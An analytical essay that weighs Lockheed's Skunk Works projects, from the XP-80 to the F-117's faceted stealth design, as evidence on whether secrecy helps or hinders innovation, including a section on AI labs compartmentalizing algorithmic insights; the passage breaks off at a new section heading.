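# Lockheed's Skunk Works as evidence on whether secrecy stifles innovation

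## What is the Skunk Works supposed to prove about secrecy?

The Skunk Works is the informal name for Lockheed's Advanced Development Projects group, an aircraft design and prototype shop that the engineer Clarence "Kelly" Johnson founded in Burbank, California, in 1943. It works largely on secret military and intelligence projects and has a reputation for finishing them quickly with few people. Its first aircraft was the XP-80, a prototype jet fighter. It later built the U-2, a spy plane that could photograph the Soviet Union from about 70,000 feet; the A-12, a CIA reconnaissance aircraft that flew at three times the speed of sound; the SR-71, the Air Force's two-seat version of the A-12; and the F-117, the first combat aircraft designed around evading radar.

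People cite that record in arguments about research in general, not only aviation. Many people who study research think it depends on shared ideas, so limiting who knows what will slow it down. The Skunk Works looks like a counterexample because it was both secretive and inventive. How good a counterexample it is depends on what kind of secrecy the group practised and exactly which claim it is meant to counter.

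### The XP-80

On June 8, 1943, Johnson was at Wright Field, an Army aircraft centre in Dayton, Ohio, with drawings for a jet fighter. The Army wanted one badly because reports of a German jet were coming in and the first American attempt, Bell Aircraft's P-59, could barely keep up with propeller fighters. Johnson promised a prototype within 180 days. *Managing Lockheed's Skunk Works*, an essay that holds the group up as a model research laboratory, quotes his memoir on what followed. A general told him that he would have a letter of intent by 1:30 that afternoon, that a plane left for Burbank at two, and that his time would start then.

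Lockheed was building about 28 aircraft a day and had almost no people, machines or floor space to spare. Johnson gathered 22 engineers he had worked with before, bought out a small machine shop for its tools, built walls from engine crates and rented a circus tent for a roof. According to Lockheed Martin's own account, *The Skunk Works® Legacy*, team members had orders not to discuss the project outside the group and to be careful how they answered the phone. An engineer named Irv Culver answered it one day with "Skonk Works," after a foul-smelling still in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*. The formal contract arrived on October 16, four months after the work started. The team finished the aircraft in 143 days.

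The 143-day figure is sound, but some of the details reported with it are less reliable. Lockheed Martin says it was seven days fewer than the Army required, which implies a limit of 150 days, whereas Johnson remembered 180. The count also ends before the first flight, which Smithsonian magazine's *Shooting Star* dates to January 8, 1944, seven months after the promise. The P-59 flew in October 1942, so the XP-80 was not the first American jet fighter, although the company says it was. DVIDS (2026), the US military's media service, makes the narrower claim that the XP-80 became the first one the Army Air Forces used operationally.

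According to Smithsonian magazine, the XP-80 flew on a British engine, and a jet specialist on loan from the British manufacturer de Havilland helped the team. The American jet effort had begun with a trade in which Britain supplied an engine and all its experimental jet data in return for a better turbine blade design. So the people in the tent kept their work secret but still drew on what others had learned. The magazine also blames fatal crashes in the P-80 programme on the rush after the Army pushed for production. The crashes killed Lockheed's chief test pilot, Milo Burcham, and later the war's top American ace, Richard Bong, as well as several others.

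### A wall around the team, or walls inside it

"Secrecy" covers several arrangements that affect research in different ways. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024), a study of how intelligence and defence agencies invent things, distinguishes two of them. External secrecy keeps a project from people outside the organisation, as when every cook in a restaurant knows the recipe for the house sauce but no customer or competitor does. Internal secrecy keeps information from colleagues, overseers or superiors within the organisation, as when the restaurant's owner mixes the spices at home and gives the cooks an unmarked jar.

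Under a need-to-know rule, people receive information only if their task requires it, whatever their rank or clearance. Hospitals have a version of this rule, under which even a senior surgeon should not open the file of a patient somebody else is treating. In compartmentalization, managers build the rule into the organisation by dividing the work so that each group sees only its own part and none can reproduce the whole.

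An organisation that keeps secrets from outsiders often ends up restricting what its own staff can see too. Joseph and Poznansky give two reasons. A spy inside the organisation can pass on only what he can see, so showing each employee less limits what a spy can reveal. Leakers have also released huge sets of documents without understanding the harm they might do, and tighter access limits what any one of them can take. But while secrecy towards outsiders deprives a team of criticism from people at other companies, or help from a professor who solved half the problem last year, secrecy within the organisation deprives it of help from colleagues.

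Secrecy mostly separated the XP-80 team from outsiders. Within the team, Johnson wanted the opposite of compartmentalization, with designers and shop mechanics dealing directly with each other and no departments in between. Compartmentalization within a project is easier to see on the U-2 a decade later. Dean (2026), in *Kelly Johnson, Skunk Works And The Days When America Did The Biggest Things*, writes that many workers might know they were building a wing for a high-altitude plane without knowing what the plane was for. Dean also traces need-to-know to these early CIA projects, which can't be right, because the Manhattan Project had used it during the war.

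### The case for openness

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta's research laboratory, takes the opposing view. "The more secretive you become, the more you slow yourself down," he says in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview he published with Manyika. He argues that science is a process of communication, in which researchers publish so that others can attack their ideas, repeat their experiments and do better. Without that check, he says, people fool themselves, and he has seen unchallenged ideas look wonderful as they rose through company hierarchies. He adds that secretive companies struggle to hire good scientists, who want to discuss their work. He thinks a really hard problem needs the whole scientific community, and he dismisses the idea of a handful of people solving one in secret as the plot of a bad science fiction film.

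In *Security Classification of Information*, a work on the US classification system for the officials who run it, Quist explains more fully how secrecy slows research. People who don't know about a result spend time rediscovering it. Other fields also lose the chance to use it, and useful ideas often come from unexpected fields. The physics of X-rays, for example, gave medicine a cancer treatment. People also share a good deal of technical knowledge through visits, phone calls and demonstrations of equipment. In open laboratories, this knowledge often passes through a "technological gatekeeper," someone who picks up news from outside and spreads it among colleagues. Studies of classified fields found no sign of gatekeepers, and information there moved mostly in written reports. Quist suggests that the need-to-know policy, which he equates with compartmentalization, may be the reason.

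These arguments concern two kinds of secrecy. LeCun is talking about publication, which is a matter of external secrecy. The organisational researchers whom Joseph and Poznansky summarise write about internal secrecy, and broadly agree that firms and agencies innovate more when their employees share ideas freely with one another, because ideas spread and divisions both compete and collaborate. Quist's points apply to both kinds.

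LeCun also says that if somebody solves a problem in secret, it probably wasn't that difficult to begin with. By that reasoning, no secret success could ever count against his position, because he could dismiss each one, including the XP-80, as an easy problem. His distinction between "blue sky" research and engineering gives him a better reply. He says publication matters most for blue-sky research, and less as the work comes to depend on know-how specific to one company. Building a fighter around an existing engine in 143 days is much closer to engineering, so someone can accept everything the Skunk Works achieved and still think secrecy is ruinous for basic science.

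### Three conclusions

People who cite the Skunk Works in defence of secrecy could be drawing any of three conclusions. The weakest is that secrecy does not always prevent innovation. A stronger one is that secrecy does little harm to innovation on average, and the strongest is that secrecy helps innovation.

One success is enough to prove the weakest claim, that secrecy does not always prevent innovation. The XP-80 is a fair example, at least for engineering work done under external secrecy, so nobody can dismiss a secret project as hopeless merely because it is secret. But few serious critics say that secrecy always prevents innovation. Quist argues that classification delays progress and wastes effort, and a project can succeed despite both.

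To show that secrecy does little to slow a project, we need to compare the time it takes in secret with the time it would take in the open, with the same people, money and deadline. The XP-80 took 143 days in secret, and nobody knows how long it would have taken in the open. If an open team would have needed 120 days, secrecy added 23 days, and if it would have needed 170, secrecy saved 27. The record fits both possibilities equally well, and a more impressive aircraft would not help us tell which is true.

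Even if we knew *O*, it would describe only one aircraft, and the claim is about an average. That average has to include secret projects that failed, which are harder to find because they stay classified or are forgotten. Joseph and Poznansky mention some that became public, including attempts to turn cats into listening devices and to spy by psychic powers. We don't know how many duller failures never became public. The XP-80, the U-2, the SR-71 and the F-117 are remembered because they worked, so a sample of only these aircraft suffers from a selection effect.

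Secrecy also does some of its harm to people outside the project, and that harm doesn't show up in the project's schedule. Quist reports the view that a 1946 decision to release wartime research in microwave electronics and computing significantly lengthened the American lead in both. If the government had kept those results secret, the wartime projects would have looked just as successful, but other people would not have done some of the work that followed years later.

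The claim that secrecy helps needs all of this, plus an explanation of how secrecy would help. Joseph and Poznansky offer a plausible one. They ask whether secret agencies innovate because of their secrecy or in spite of it, and answer with a mathematical model of a researcher and a manager. In an open agency, the researcher needs the manager's approval even to try out a strange idea, and the manager refuses because he will share the blame if it goes wrong. In a secret agency, the researcher can run the trial without telling the manager and come back with evidence. The manager would have to stop the work if he heard about it, so he prefers not to ask. Some risky ideas therefore survive that an open agency would have rejected before they were tried. The model shows that secrecy could help in this way, but not how often it does. Joseph and Poznansky also say that the same freedom produced some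 of the CIA's shameful failures, including its MKULTRA experiments in mind control.

The XP-80 is poor evidence for this mechanism. The Army had approved the idea and Lockheed's chairman had told Johnson to go ahead, though he expected nothing to come of it, so nobody had to hide it from a reluctant manager. Other things could also explain the project's success. Johnson picked his own engineers and had his own purchasing department, and the Army supplied guns, radio and wheels within days. Johnson had also been pestering his bosses for some time for an experimental shop where designers and mechanics could work side by side. The reason he gave was to avoid delays, and he didn't mention secrecy. The tent gave him the shop and the secrecy together, so we can't tell from the project's success which one mattered.

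### Why AI developers face the question

The companies that build advanced AI systems now have to decide how much their own researchers may know. Security specialists worry about the theft of algorithmic insights, ideas that make a model better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the RAND research organisation (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 such ideas halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Some of the most valuable insights are short enough to remember, so a company can't secure them by locking them on a guarded server, as it can with a finished model. Participants in RAND's expert workshop said that the attention mechanism behind today's language models could have leaked in a casual conversation at a party.

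RAND's central answer is compartmentalization, with stricter levels for more skilled thieves. The report gives the example of a fictional Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how a colleague's secret training recipe depends on it. With no restrictions, she asks on the company chat and gets the whole recipe, in a channel that dozens of people can read. Under informal need-to-know, she asks through her manager and receives a summary. At the next level, the two teams have codewords, and a cleared researcher prepares a sanitised version that is sent through a monitored channel. The level after that adds separate encryption keys and approval by two people. At the top level, the teams work in isolated buildings, and Dr. Chen doesn't know who is on the other team. An administrative office passes on her question, and two people carry the answer over on removable media.

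All of these barriers separate people within the company. Johnson's engineers had orders not to discuss their work outside the tent, which is different from being unable to ask the next team how its part works. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that restricting people to one area is particularly hard in AI research, because researchers often need to combine insights from several.

They leave open whether the protection is worth the drawbacks, and their experts disagreed about it. On both sides, most accepted that security was needed and that strong security would have serious drawbacks. The panel was not well placed to judge what the research would lose, because most of its 20 members specialized in some branch of security and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise.

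## How fast, cheap and capable were the U-2 and the A-12?

The U-2 and the A-12 are better tests of what the Skunk Works could do than the XP-80, which was a familiar kind of fighter. The CIA paid for both spy planes, and its historians recorded enough dates and prices to compare what Johnson promised with what he delivered.

Pedlow and Welzenbach (1992), in *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance*, base their history of the U-2 on the agency's files and interviews with many of the people involved. Censors blacked out the prices in one public copy, but a later CIA release shows them.

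### A design the Air Force rejected

In May 1954 Lockheed offered the Air Force a high-altitude spy plane called the CL-282, and the Air Force turned it down. It had already committed to the Bell X-16 and the Martin RB-57, a modified bomber. Some officials argued that the X-16 was more useful than the CL-282 because it had two engines, wheels and an armoured, pressurised cockpit.

According to Pedlow and Welzenbach, Allen Donovan, who sat on a panel advising the Air Force on intelligence, thought building to combat standards was the wrong approach because it added too much weight. At 70,000 feet the air is so thin that a jet engine gives only about 6 percent of its sea-level thrust. To stay up there, an aircraft has to be very light and have long, narrow wings like a sailplane's. Military rules required wings strong enough for high speeds and sharp turns, and the extra structure would weigh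 enough to cancel the benefit of the sailplane wing. Donovan argued that the CL-282 could safely ignore those rules because it would fly above the Soviet fighters.

Edwin Land, the inventor of the instant camera, became a more influential supporter of the design. He led a small group advising President Eisenhower on intelligence. Eisenhower authorised the project on November 24, 1954, and gave it to the CIA, partly to avoid Pentagon bureaucracy and rivalry between the services.

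A few days earlier an Air Force officer, Major John Seaberg, had compared four candidate aircraft and found the Bell, Fairchild and Lockheed designs close aerodynamically. But he thought the General Electric J73 engine in Johnson's proposal was not good enough, and he showed that the Lockheed plane would be competitive with Pratt & Whitney's J57. The U-2 flew with the J57. So outside scientists and Air Force analysts had spent months arguing over the design before Johnson's team started building in secret. LeCun worries that secret projects miss this sort of criticism, but the U-2 got a good deal of it early on.

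### Eight months to a first flight

Johnson started work within days of the approval, before he had a contract. On December 9 he wrote a 23-page report promising a first flight by August 2, 1955. The first aircraft was ready on July 25, and a cargo plane took it to Groom Lake, a dry lake bed in Nevada. A week later the test pilot, Tony LeVier, was amazed to find himself in the air during a 70-knot taxi run. He landed, but the tyres burst and the brakes caught fire.

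The first planned flight followed on August 4, and the official one, with visitors watching, on August 8. Pedlow and Welzenbach credit Johnson with meeting his eight-month deadline, though the accidental flight came a day before it and the planned one two days after. The two-day delay was minor compared with Bell's schedule, which had the X-16 prototype finished no earlier than the spring of 1956.

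The U-2 that flew in August was not yet a working spy plane. Pratt & Whitney was sending all the J57 engines of the version Johnson wanted to an Air Force programme, so the first U-2s used another version that was 276 pounds heavier and gave 10,200 pounds of thrust instead of 13,000. It also tended to cut out at high altitude. On September 22 an engine cut out at 64,000 feet, restarted briefly and cut out again at 60,000, and the pilot could not restart it until the plane had descended to 35,000. Pilots called the worst part of the climb, between 57,000 and 65,000 feet, the "badlands." The problem lasted until the better engines arrived in the spring of 1956.

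Secrecy may have made the engine shortage worse. Officials had decided that a separate engine contract might expose the project, so they diverted engines that the Air Force had ordered for other aircraft. An Air Force colonel once had to have some secretly removed from a shipment meant for Boeing tankers. But the Air Force had first claim on the engines anyway, and an order placed openly might have taken just as long to fill.

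In November 1954 Land's group estimated that organising, building and deploying the aircraft would take 20 months. The first U-2 crossed into the Soviet Union in July 1956, 20 months later. Meeting that estimate is more impressive than the eight-month figure, because the longer period also covered the cameras, the pressure suits, the pilots' training and the engine trouble. The programme had three fatal crashes in 1956. People at the time believed that faults in the pilots' life-support equipment had caused several of the early accidents, but we can't tell from this whether a slower programme would have avoided them.

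### What the $18,977,597 paid for

Lockheed asked the CIA for $26 million for 20 airframes, a two-seat trainer and spare parts. The agency's general counsel, Lawrence Houston, insisted he could budget only $22.5 million, because the rest of a $35 million fund had to pay for cameras and life-support equipment. They settled on $22.5 million and agreed to a review three-quarters of the way through in case costs were heading above that figure.

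According to the CIA release, the review proved unnecessary. When the two sides settled the bill in the spring of 1958, it came to $18,977,597, of which $1,952,055 was Lockheed's profit. That is about $949,000 per aircraft and 16 percent less than the contract allowed. Richelson (2013), in *The Secret History of the U-2 — and Area 51*, calls the result "a miracle in today's defense contracting world."

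The low price covers only the airframes. The Air Force supplied the engines, pilot training, weather information and much of the staff. The CIA paid separately for the cameras and life-support gear, for which the $35 million fund had $12.5 million left. If the agency spent all of that, each aircraft cost about $1.6 million, excluding engines and the construction of the Nevada test base.

Lockheed also saved money by reusing its own work. The CIA historians write that it made all of the U-2 except the wings and tail with the jigs and dies of an existing fighter, the F-104. Chris Pocock, a British historian of the U-2 whose comments Richelson publishes, doubts that only the wings and tail were new. He thinks the change from the J73 engine to the J57 required a different shape for the rear fuselage, though he still considers the aircraft a bargain. But Lockheed had already designed and tooled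 up for much of it, so the price is weak evidence of what the Skunk Works would charge for something entirely new. Even the U-2R, a later redesign of the same aircraft, cost $7.1 million each, almost ten times as much as the originals.

### Old ideas and new ones in the U-2

The U-2 had an 80-foot wingspan and a 50-foot fuselage, according to a CIA data sheet. Johnson bolted two separate wings to the sides of the fuselage, as sailplane builders did, instead of running the main wing beam through it as on most aircraft. This left room for a camera between the pilot and the engine. He attached the tail with just three bolts. The wings held nearly all the fuel. The landing gear weighed 208 pounds and had one set of wheels behind the other, like a bicycle's, with small supports under the wings that the pilot dropped after takeoff.

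The resulting aircraft was very fragile. To reduce the stress from gusts at lower altitudes, Johnson borrowed another sailplane idea, a mechanism that set the control surfaces to hold the nose slightly up. At its maximum altitude, the aircraft would stall if it flew too slowly and start to shake if it flew too fast, and only 6 knots separated the two speeds. Either stalling or shaking could tear off the wings or tail. Sailplanes already had many of these features, and Johnson's achievement was to make them work together on a jet that could cross a continent.

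Some of the most original work happened outside Lockheed. According to Pedlow and Welzenbach, standard aerial cameras could pick out objects 20 to 25 feet across from 33,000 feet. Intelligence analysts wanted to see objects smaller than 10 feet from more than twice as high, which required a camera almost four times as good. James Baker, a lens designer at Harvard, first spent a few weeks improving the lenses of an existing Air Force camera so that it would be ready for the first flights. He then designed new lenses with a computer program that calculated how light would pass through them. His B camera used a single lens to photograph from one horizon to the other and became the standard camera for the job. A larger camera with a much longer focal length failed because it was too sensitive to the aircraft's vibration.

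Ordinary fuel was another problem, since it would boil away at high altitude. Shell developed a special kerosene from byproducts that it normally put into a fly spray called Flit. Supplying the U-2 in 1955 used so much of these byproducts that there was a national shortage of the spray.

The U-2 did what Eisenhower's advisers had hoped and immediately became the most important American source of intelligence on the Soviet Union, but Soviet radar tracked it from its first mission. NASA's *Unlimited Horizons*, a history of the U-2, quotes Land's warning that safe flights "may last only a few years" before the Soviets developed defences that could reach 70,000 feet. Safe flights lasted until May 1, 1960, when a missile brought down the U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers.

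### The contest with Convair

By then Lockheed was already working on a successor. It had to compete for the job, according to *Archangel* (Robarge, 2012), a history of the A-12 by the CIA's chief historian. The Skunk Works began designing in April 1958, aiming for Mach 3, three times the speed of sound, at more than 90,000 feet. Johnson's team numbered its designs from A-1 upward. Lockheed's main rival was Convair, which was building the supersonic B-58 Hustler bomber for the Air Force.

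Convair's first serious proposal, FISH, was a piloted aircraft that would drop from beneath an enlarged B-58 and fly at Mach 4.2. It was smaller than Lockheed's A-11 and harder for radar to detect. But its ramjet engines were unproven, and nobody knew whether the carrier plane could reach the speed needed to launch it. The Air Force cancelled the enlarged B-58 in June 1959, which left FISH without a carrier plane. Land's committee also rejected the A-11, because it would show up too clearly on radar.

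Convair and Lockheed submitted new designs in August. Convair's KINGFISH and Lockheed's A-12 would each take off from a runway and use two Pratt & Whitney J58 engines. The A-12 had slightly better projected performance and a significantly lower projected price. KINGFISH had the smaller radar cross section, so the CIA's representatives preferred it at first. Lockheed won because it had delivered the U-2 on time and under budget and knew how to run a secret project, while Convair's B-58 had suffered delays and cost overruns.

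The selection panel gave Lockheed until January 1, 1960, to show that it could make the A-12 harder to detect. Engineers put a full-size model on a pylon and took radar readings from different angles. They gave the body a flatter, more cobra-like shape and made the rudders from layers of nonmetallic material. They also planned to add a caesium compound to the fuel to make the exhaust less visible to radar.

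These changes worked, but they lowered the altitude the aircraft could reach. Johnson had to take out 1,000 pounds of weight and add 2,000 pounds of fuel to reach a new target of 91,000 feet, down from his proposed maximum of 97,600 feet. He joked in his log that the project had gone from ten to twelve times as hard as anything the team had done, matching the A-12's design number.

### Building in titanium

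Air friction at Mach 3 would heat most of the A-12's skin to between 500 and 600 degrees Fahrenheit, and parts near the engines to more than 1,000. Aluminium could not withstand that heat and steel was too heavy, so Lockheed made more than 90 percent of the airframe from a titanium alloy, which was almost as strong as stainless steel at half the weight. At first Lockheed had to reject 95 percent of what its supplier sent. The raw metal was so scarce that some of it came from the Soviet Union through covert purchases.

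Titanium was also so hard that it broke the drills. Mechanics had to devise new tools for it, and by the end of the programme a drill bit could make 100 holes before it needed sharpening. The metal was sensitive to even small amounts of other chemicals, and ink from one brand of pen contained enough chlorine to etch a sheet.

Robarge reports that spot-welded wing panels made in the summer failed after six or seven weeks, while those made in the winter lasted indefinitely. Workers treated the panels with acid and then washed them with water from the Burbank supply. The city added a lot of chlorine to the water only in summer, to prevent algae, and the chlorine was damaging the titanium. The failures stopped after Lockheed switched to distilled water.

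In another case, the heads fell off bolts when the bolts got hot. Mechanics had been using cadmium-plated wrenches, which left enough cadmium on the bolts to weaken them. Lockheed had to search hundreds of toolboxes and remove the wrenches.

Neither fault would have been obvious to someone who saw only his own part of the work. A welder could weld a panel correctly and still have it fail because of the water used at a later step. An engineer could not tell from a broken bolt which wrench a mechanic had used on it. To find the causes, someone had to connect facts from different parts of the factory, which is harder when people are not allowed to ask questions.

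### Fuel, leaks and the engine inlet

The A-12's fuel tanks would reach about 350 degrees, hot enough for existing fuels to boil off or explode, so the aircraft needed a new fuel. A lighted match could not ignite the new fuel, and starting the engines required a separate chemical that exploded on contact with air. The fuel also served as a coolant on its way to the engines. The lubricants had to work at such high temperatures that they were nearly solid at room temperature, and the ground crew had to heat them before each flight.

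Lockheed never found a sealant for the A-12's fuel tanks that could both resist the fuel and stretch as the metal expanded and contracted. Nobody noticed the problem until crews fueled the first aircraft at the test site and the sealant broke down. From then on, the A-12 leaked on the ground, and its crews accepted five to 60 drops a minute, depending on where the leak was. They put in just enough fuel for takeoff. The pilot then refueled from a tanker in the air and climbed at once to operating altitude, where the metal expanded and closed the gaps.

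The engines caused the longest delays. Pratt & Whitney had designed the J58 in 1956 for a Navy project that came to nothing. It had to rework the engine so heavily for the A-12 that one of its engineers could not name any part made from the same material as before. In January 1962 Johnson wrote that Pratt & Whitney's troubles were "desperate." He and the CIA had already decided to start flying with an older engine, the J75, which could take the plane only to Mach 1.6. The first A-12 with two J58s flew in January 1963.

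A jet engine can't take in air at Mach 3 directly, so Lockheed put a movable cone, or "spike," in front of each engine to slow and compress the incoming air. Without the spikes, Robarge writes, the J58s would have produced only about a fifth of the power the aircraft needed.

Air entering at supersonic speed forms a shock wave, and the spike had to move to keep that wave in the right place. The first mechanical controls sometimes moved the spike too slowly to follow the shock wave, and the flow into the engine broke down. Pilots called this an "unstart." The aircraft shook and swung violently to one side, sometimes hard enough to smash the pilot's head against the cockpit. It happened mostly between Mach 2.5 and 2.9, as the plane accelerated towards its cruising speed.

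After more than a year and a change of subcontractor, Lockheed had a faster electronic control. This cured the problem only at lower speeds, so the engineers redesigned the inlet to let the spike move by as much as 26 inches. They did much of the testing in a NASA wind tunnel, mostly at night, because the tunnel drew too much power from the local grid during the day. In March 1965, after well over 10,000 wind tunnel tests, the inlet was still giving trouble. That August, an A-12 flew a simulated mission of nearly five and a half hours with no inlet failure.

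### Late and over budget

According to Robarge, Lockheed signed the contract for 12 A-12s in February 1960, but the schedule began to slip early the next year, and the price rose with the delays.

| | Original promise | Revised plan or result |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $96.6 million for 12 aircraft | Over $161 million for 10 aircraft |
| Price per aircraft | About $8 million | About $16 million |
| First delivery | May 1961 | Left Burbank in February 1962 |
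| Official first flight | About May 1961 | April 30, 1962 |
| Speed | Mach 3.2 cruise | Mach 3 first reached in July 1963 |

Richard Bissell, who ran the project at the CIA, wrote to Johnson in 1961 that the latest delay was "extremely shocking" and that he hoped there would be no more, short of a severe earthquake in Burbank. The agency sent an aeronautical engineer to work at Lockheed and monitor the programme.

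The cut to ten aircraft did not last, and Lockheed had delivered 15 by the middle of 1964. In November 1963 the CIA's director told President Johnson that the agency had spent $400 million and needed another $300 million for the 15 aircraft that it and the Air Force had ordered. That $700 million is not directly comparable with Lockheed's first quotation, because it probably includes other costs such as engine development. The agency's own history, as Pocock summarises it for Richelson, puts the cost at more than $20 million an aircraft. Even that is more than twice the original price, and the CIA's head of science and technology complained that the project was ruining the agency's reputation for working quickly and cheaply.

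First flight was an even less useful milestone for the A-12 than for the U-2. By early 1965 the fleet had flown almost 1,745 hours, but only about 13 of those were at Mach 3 or above. Heat kept damaging the wiring, and engineers had to replace much of it. Bolts, pens and metal shavings left inside the engine housings had caused 18 engine removals by July 1963. The remedy included giving workers overalls without breast pockets.

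Some of these problems came from doing something new, but Johnson did not think all of them did. In August 1965, after a senior CIA officer came to see him about the remaining problems, he moved to the test site full time. He wrote in his log that a third of the trouble came from "bum engineering." He tightened inspections and increased supervision of the electrical group by 500 percent. This complicates the view that the Skunk Works succeeded because of light management, since its founder decided that his own project needed more management.

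The CIA declared the A-12 ready in November 1965, five years and nine months after the contract. It had reached Mach 3.29 and 90,000 feet, close to what Johnson had promised, but its range was shorter than planned. Three aircraft had crashed in testing by the end of that year, and all three pilots had ejected safely.

### From the A-12 to the SR-71

The A-12 never flew over the Soviet Union, the job for which the CIA had ordered it. After the loss of Powers's U-2, American presidents did not want to send pilots there again, and by 1965 satellites could photograph the country without them. New Soviet radar could also track the A-12 despite the work on its shape. The plane flew its first mission in May 1967, from Okinawa, and flew 29 in all.

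While the A-12 was still in testing, the Air Force ordered two other versions of it, the SR-71 and the YF-12A, a fighter meant to intercept bombers. Sharing the development costs made the A-12 somewhat cheaper for the CIA, but the new orders also made the plane harder to hide, because the Pentagon could not openly explain the spending. President Johnson revealed the YF-12A in February 1964, under the misleading name A-11, and the SR-71 in July. The government cancelled the A-12 in 1968, after the Air Force had put its SR-71s into service.

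The SR-71 became much better known than the A-12, but it came out of the same development effort. Lockheed had learned to build in titanium and control the engine inlets on the CIA's aircraft, largely with the CIA's money. Anyone counting the Skunk Works' successes as evidence for secrecy should therefore be careful about counting the two aircraft separately. The SR-71 was also never as secret as the A-12, because the public had known about it since 1964.

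### Was an open programme any worse?

The B-58 is the natural comparison for the A-12, since it was a fast, difficult aircraft of the same period and the public knew about it. The 1959 selection panel counted the B-58's delays and overruns against Convair, which built it. But Robarge mentions these only briefly and gives no figures, and the A-12 also had delays and overruns. To say that the secret project did better, we would need to know how far each missed its targets, and allow for the A-12 having to fly faster and higher.

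Convair's KINGFISH would have been a closer match, but it was never built. It was designed to use the same J58 engines, so it would have had to wait for them too. A good part of the A-12's delay was therefore probably not Lockheed's fault, and Convair might have done no better. Lockheed's lower price is harder to defend, because it counted in the company's favour in 1959 and the cost of each aircraft had doubled within about two years. We don't know whether Convair's estimate would have held up any better.

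The U-2 deserves its reputation for fast development, and its airframes were cheap. The A-12 was an extraordinary aircraft, but it was neither quick to develop nor cheap by the standard Lockheed set for itself. Secrecy can't explain the difference, because both projects were secret and Johnson ran them for the same customer in much the same way. He could start the U-2 from an existing fighter, an existing engine and proven sailplane-building techniques, but he had to develop almost everything for the A-12, even the drill bits.

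## How did the F-117 grow out of a published Soviet paper?

The F-117 looked like no earlier aircraft, but Lockheed took many of its parts from planes already in service. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* (1992), the engines came from the Navy's F/A-18, the navigation system from the B-52 bomber and the flight-control computers from the F-16. Some of the mathematics behind the shape came from work that Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at a Soviet military radar institute, had published openly in 1962.

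### A tenth of the distance

In the 1973 war with Egypt and Syria, Israel lost 109 aircraft in 18 days, mostly to radar-guided missiles and anti-aircraft guns. In *Skunk Works*, his memoir with Janos, Ben Rich describes a Pentagon briefing at which analysts applied that loss rate to a war with the Soviet Union and concluded that it would decimate the US Air Force in 17 days. Rich took over the Skunk Works from Kelly Johnson in January 1975.

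DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research, had already asked five aircraft companies in 1974 how small a radar echo a plane would need and whether they could build such a plane. In *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, Westwick (2021) writes that the aim was to cut the distance at which Soviet radar could detect an American aircraft by a factor of ten.

A radar pulse spreads out on its way to the aircraft, and the echo spreads out again on its way back. Each trip weakens the signal by the square of the distance, so the echo weakens by the fourth power. To get ten times closer before being detected, an aircraft needs a radar cross section 10,000 times smaller. Engineers couldn't shrink the plane itself that much, so they had to keep it at full size and reduce its echo through shape and materials.

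### Why flat panels work

A flat metal panel reflects radar much as a mirror reflects a torch beam. Most of the reflected energy goes straight back when the panel faces the radar squarely, but if the panel is tilted, most of it goes off in another direction and the radar never receives it. A rounded surface is harder to hide because some part of it usually faces the radar, wherever the radar is.

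Tilting a flat panel away from a radar greatly reduces its echo. For a panel facing the radar, the standard formula for radar cross section is 4πA²/λ², where A is the panel's area and λ is the radar's wavelength. A panel one metre square, facing a radar with a three-centimetre wavelength, has a radar cross section of about 14,000 square metres. If the panel leans back 30 degrees, the same theory gives about one square metre at most. If it leans back towards one corner, so that it looks like a diamond from the front, the cross section is below a thousandth of a square metre. Rich once used a legal pad to show an interviewer how turning and tilting a panel shrinks its echo, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Denys Overholser, Stealth Pioneer Whose Work Led to the F-117*.

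These figures come from an approximation called physical optics. A radar wave sets up electric currents in the metal it hits, and those currents produce the echo. Physical optics treats the current at each point as if the panel went on forever. But a real panel has edges, and the current near them behaves differently, sending waves in many directions, including back to the radar. When a panel faces the radar, this edge echo is tiny compared with the main one. Once a designer has tilted all the panels away, the edges may produce much of the remaining echo, so physical optics is least reliable for the shapes a stealth designer most wants to compare.

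Ufimtsev worked out how to include the edges when calculating an echo. Richelson (2013) reproduces the Air Force's translation of Ufimtsev's work in *Area 51, Secret Aircraft and Soviet MiGs*, a collection of declassified documents. According to the translation's foreword, Ufimtsev took account of the additional currents near an edge, which fade quickly with distance from it. Adding the waves from those currents to the physical optics result gives a better estimate of the whole echo. The theory applies to sharp-edged objects in general and is not a method for designing aircraft.

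### Echo 1 and the Hopeless Diamond

Denys Overholser, a 36-year-old mathematician and radar specialist at the Skunk Works, saw how to apply the Soviet paper to an aircraft. As Rich and Janos tell it, he came to Rich's office in April 1975 and proposed dividing an aircraft into thousands of flat triangles, calculating the radar echo from each and adding the echoes up. He wanted six months to write the software, and Rich gave him three. Overholser and Bill Schroeder, a mathematician who came out of retirement to help, finished the program, called Echo 1, in five weeks.

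Flat triangles suited the computers of 1975. Across a flat panel, the timing of the reflected wave changes at a steady rate, so one formula can calculate a whole triangle's contribution to the reflection from the positions of its three corners. On a curved surface the rate varies from place to place, so the computer has to add up many small patches. Rich and Janos write that these computers lacked the storage and memory for rounded shapes, and that more powerful ones later made the curved B-2 bomber possible.

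Facets were still partly Lockheed's choice, since its rival Northrop used curves in the same period. Westwick (2024), in *Hayalet Uçaklar Teknik Evrim*, the Turkish edition of his book *Stealth*, explains that Lockheed relied on computer codes while Northrop's designers depended more on physical intuition. Because Lockheed's team trusted its program, it had good reason to keep to shapes the program could handle.

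On May 5, Overholser and a designer, Dick Scherrer, brought Rich a sketch of a faceted arrowhead they called the Hopeless Diamond. Overholser predicted that it would be a thousand times less visible to radar than the D-21, a Lockheed drone with the smallest radar cross section the Skunk Works had achieved.

Many of Rich's senior engineers hated the diamond design. Johnson, by then a consultant, kicked Rich and told him it would never get off the ground. The head of aerodynamics suggested burning Overholser at the stake, though he changed his mind after a couple of hours of explanation. Johnson bet Rich a quarter that the D-21 would do better. On September 14, 1975, they put wooden models of both in a test chamber, and the diamond matched Overholser's prediction, which settled the argument. Like the U-2, the design met much criticism despite the secrecy, but this time it came from colleagues,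 who understood aircraft much better than radar.

### How much credit Ufimtsev deserves

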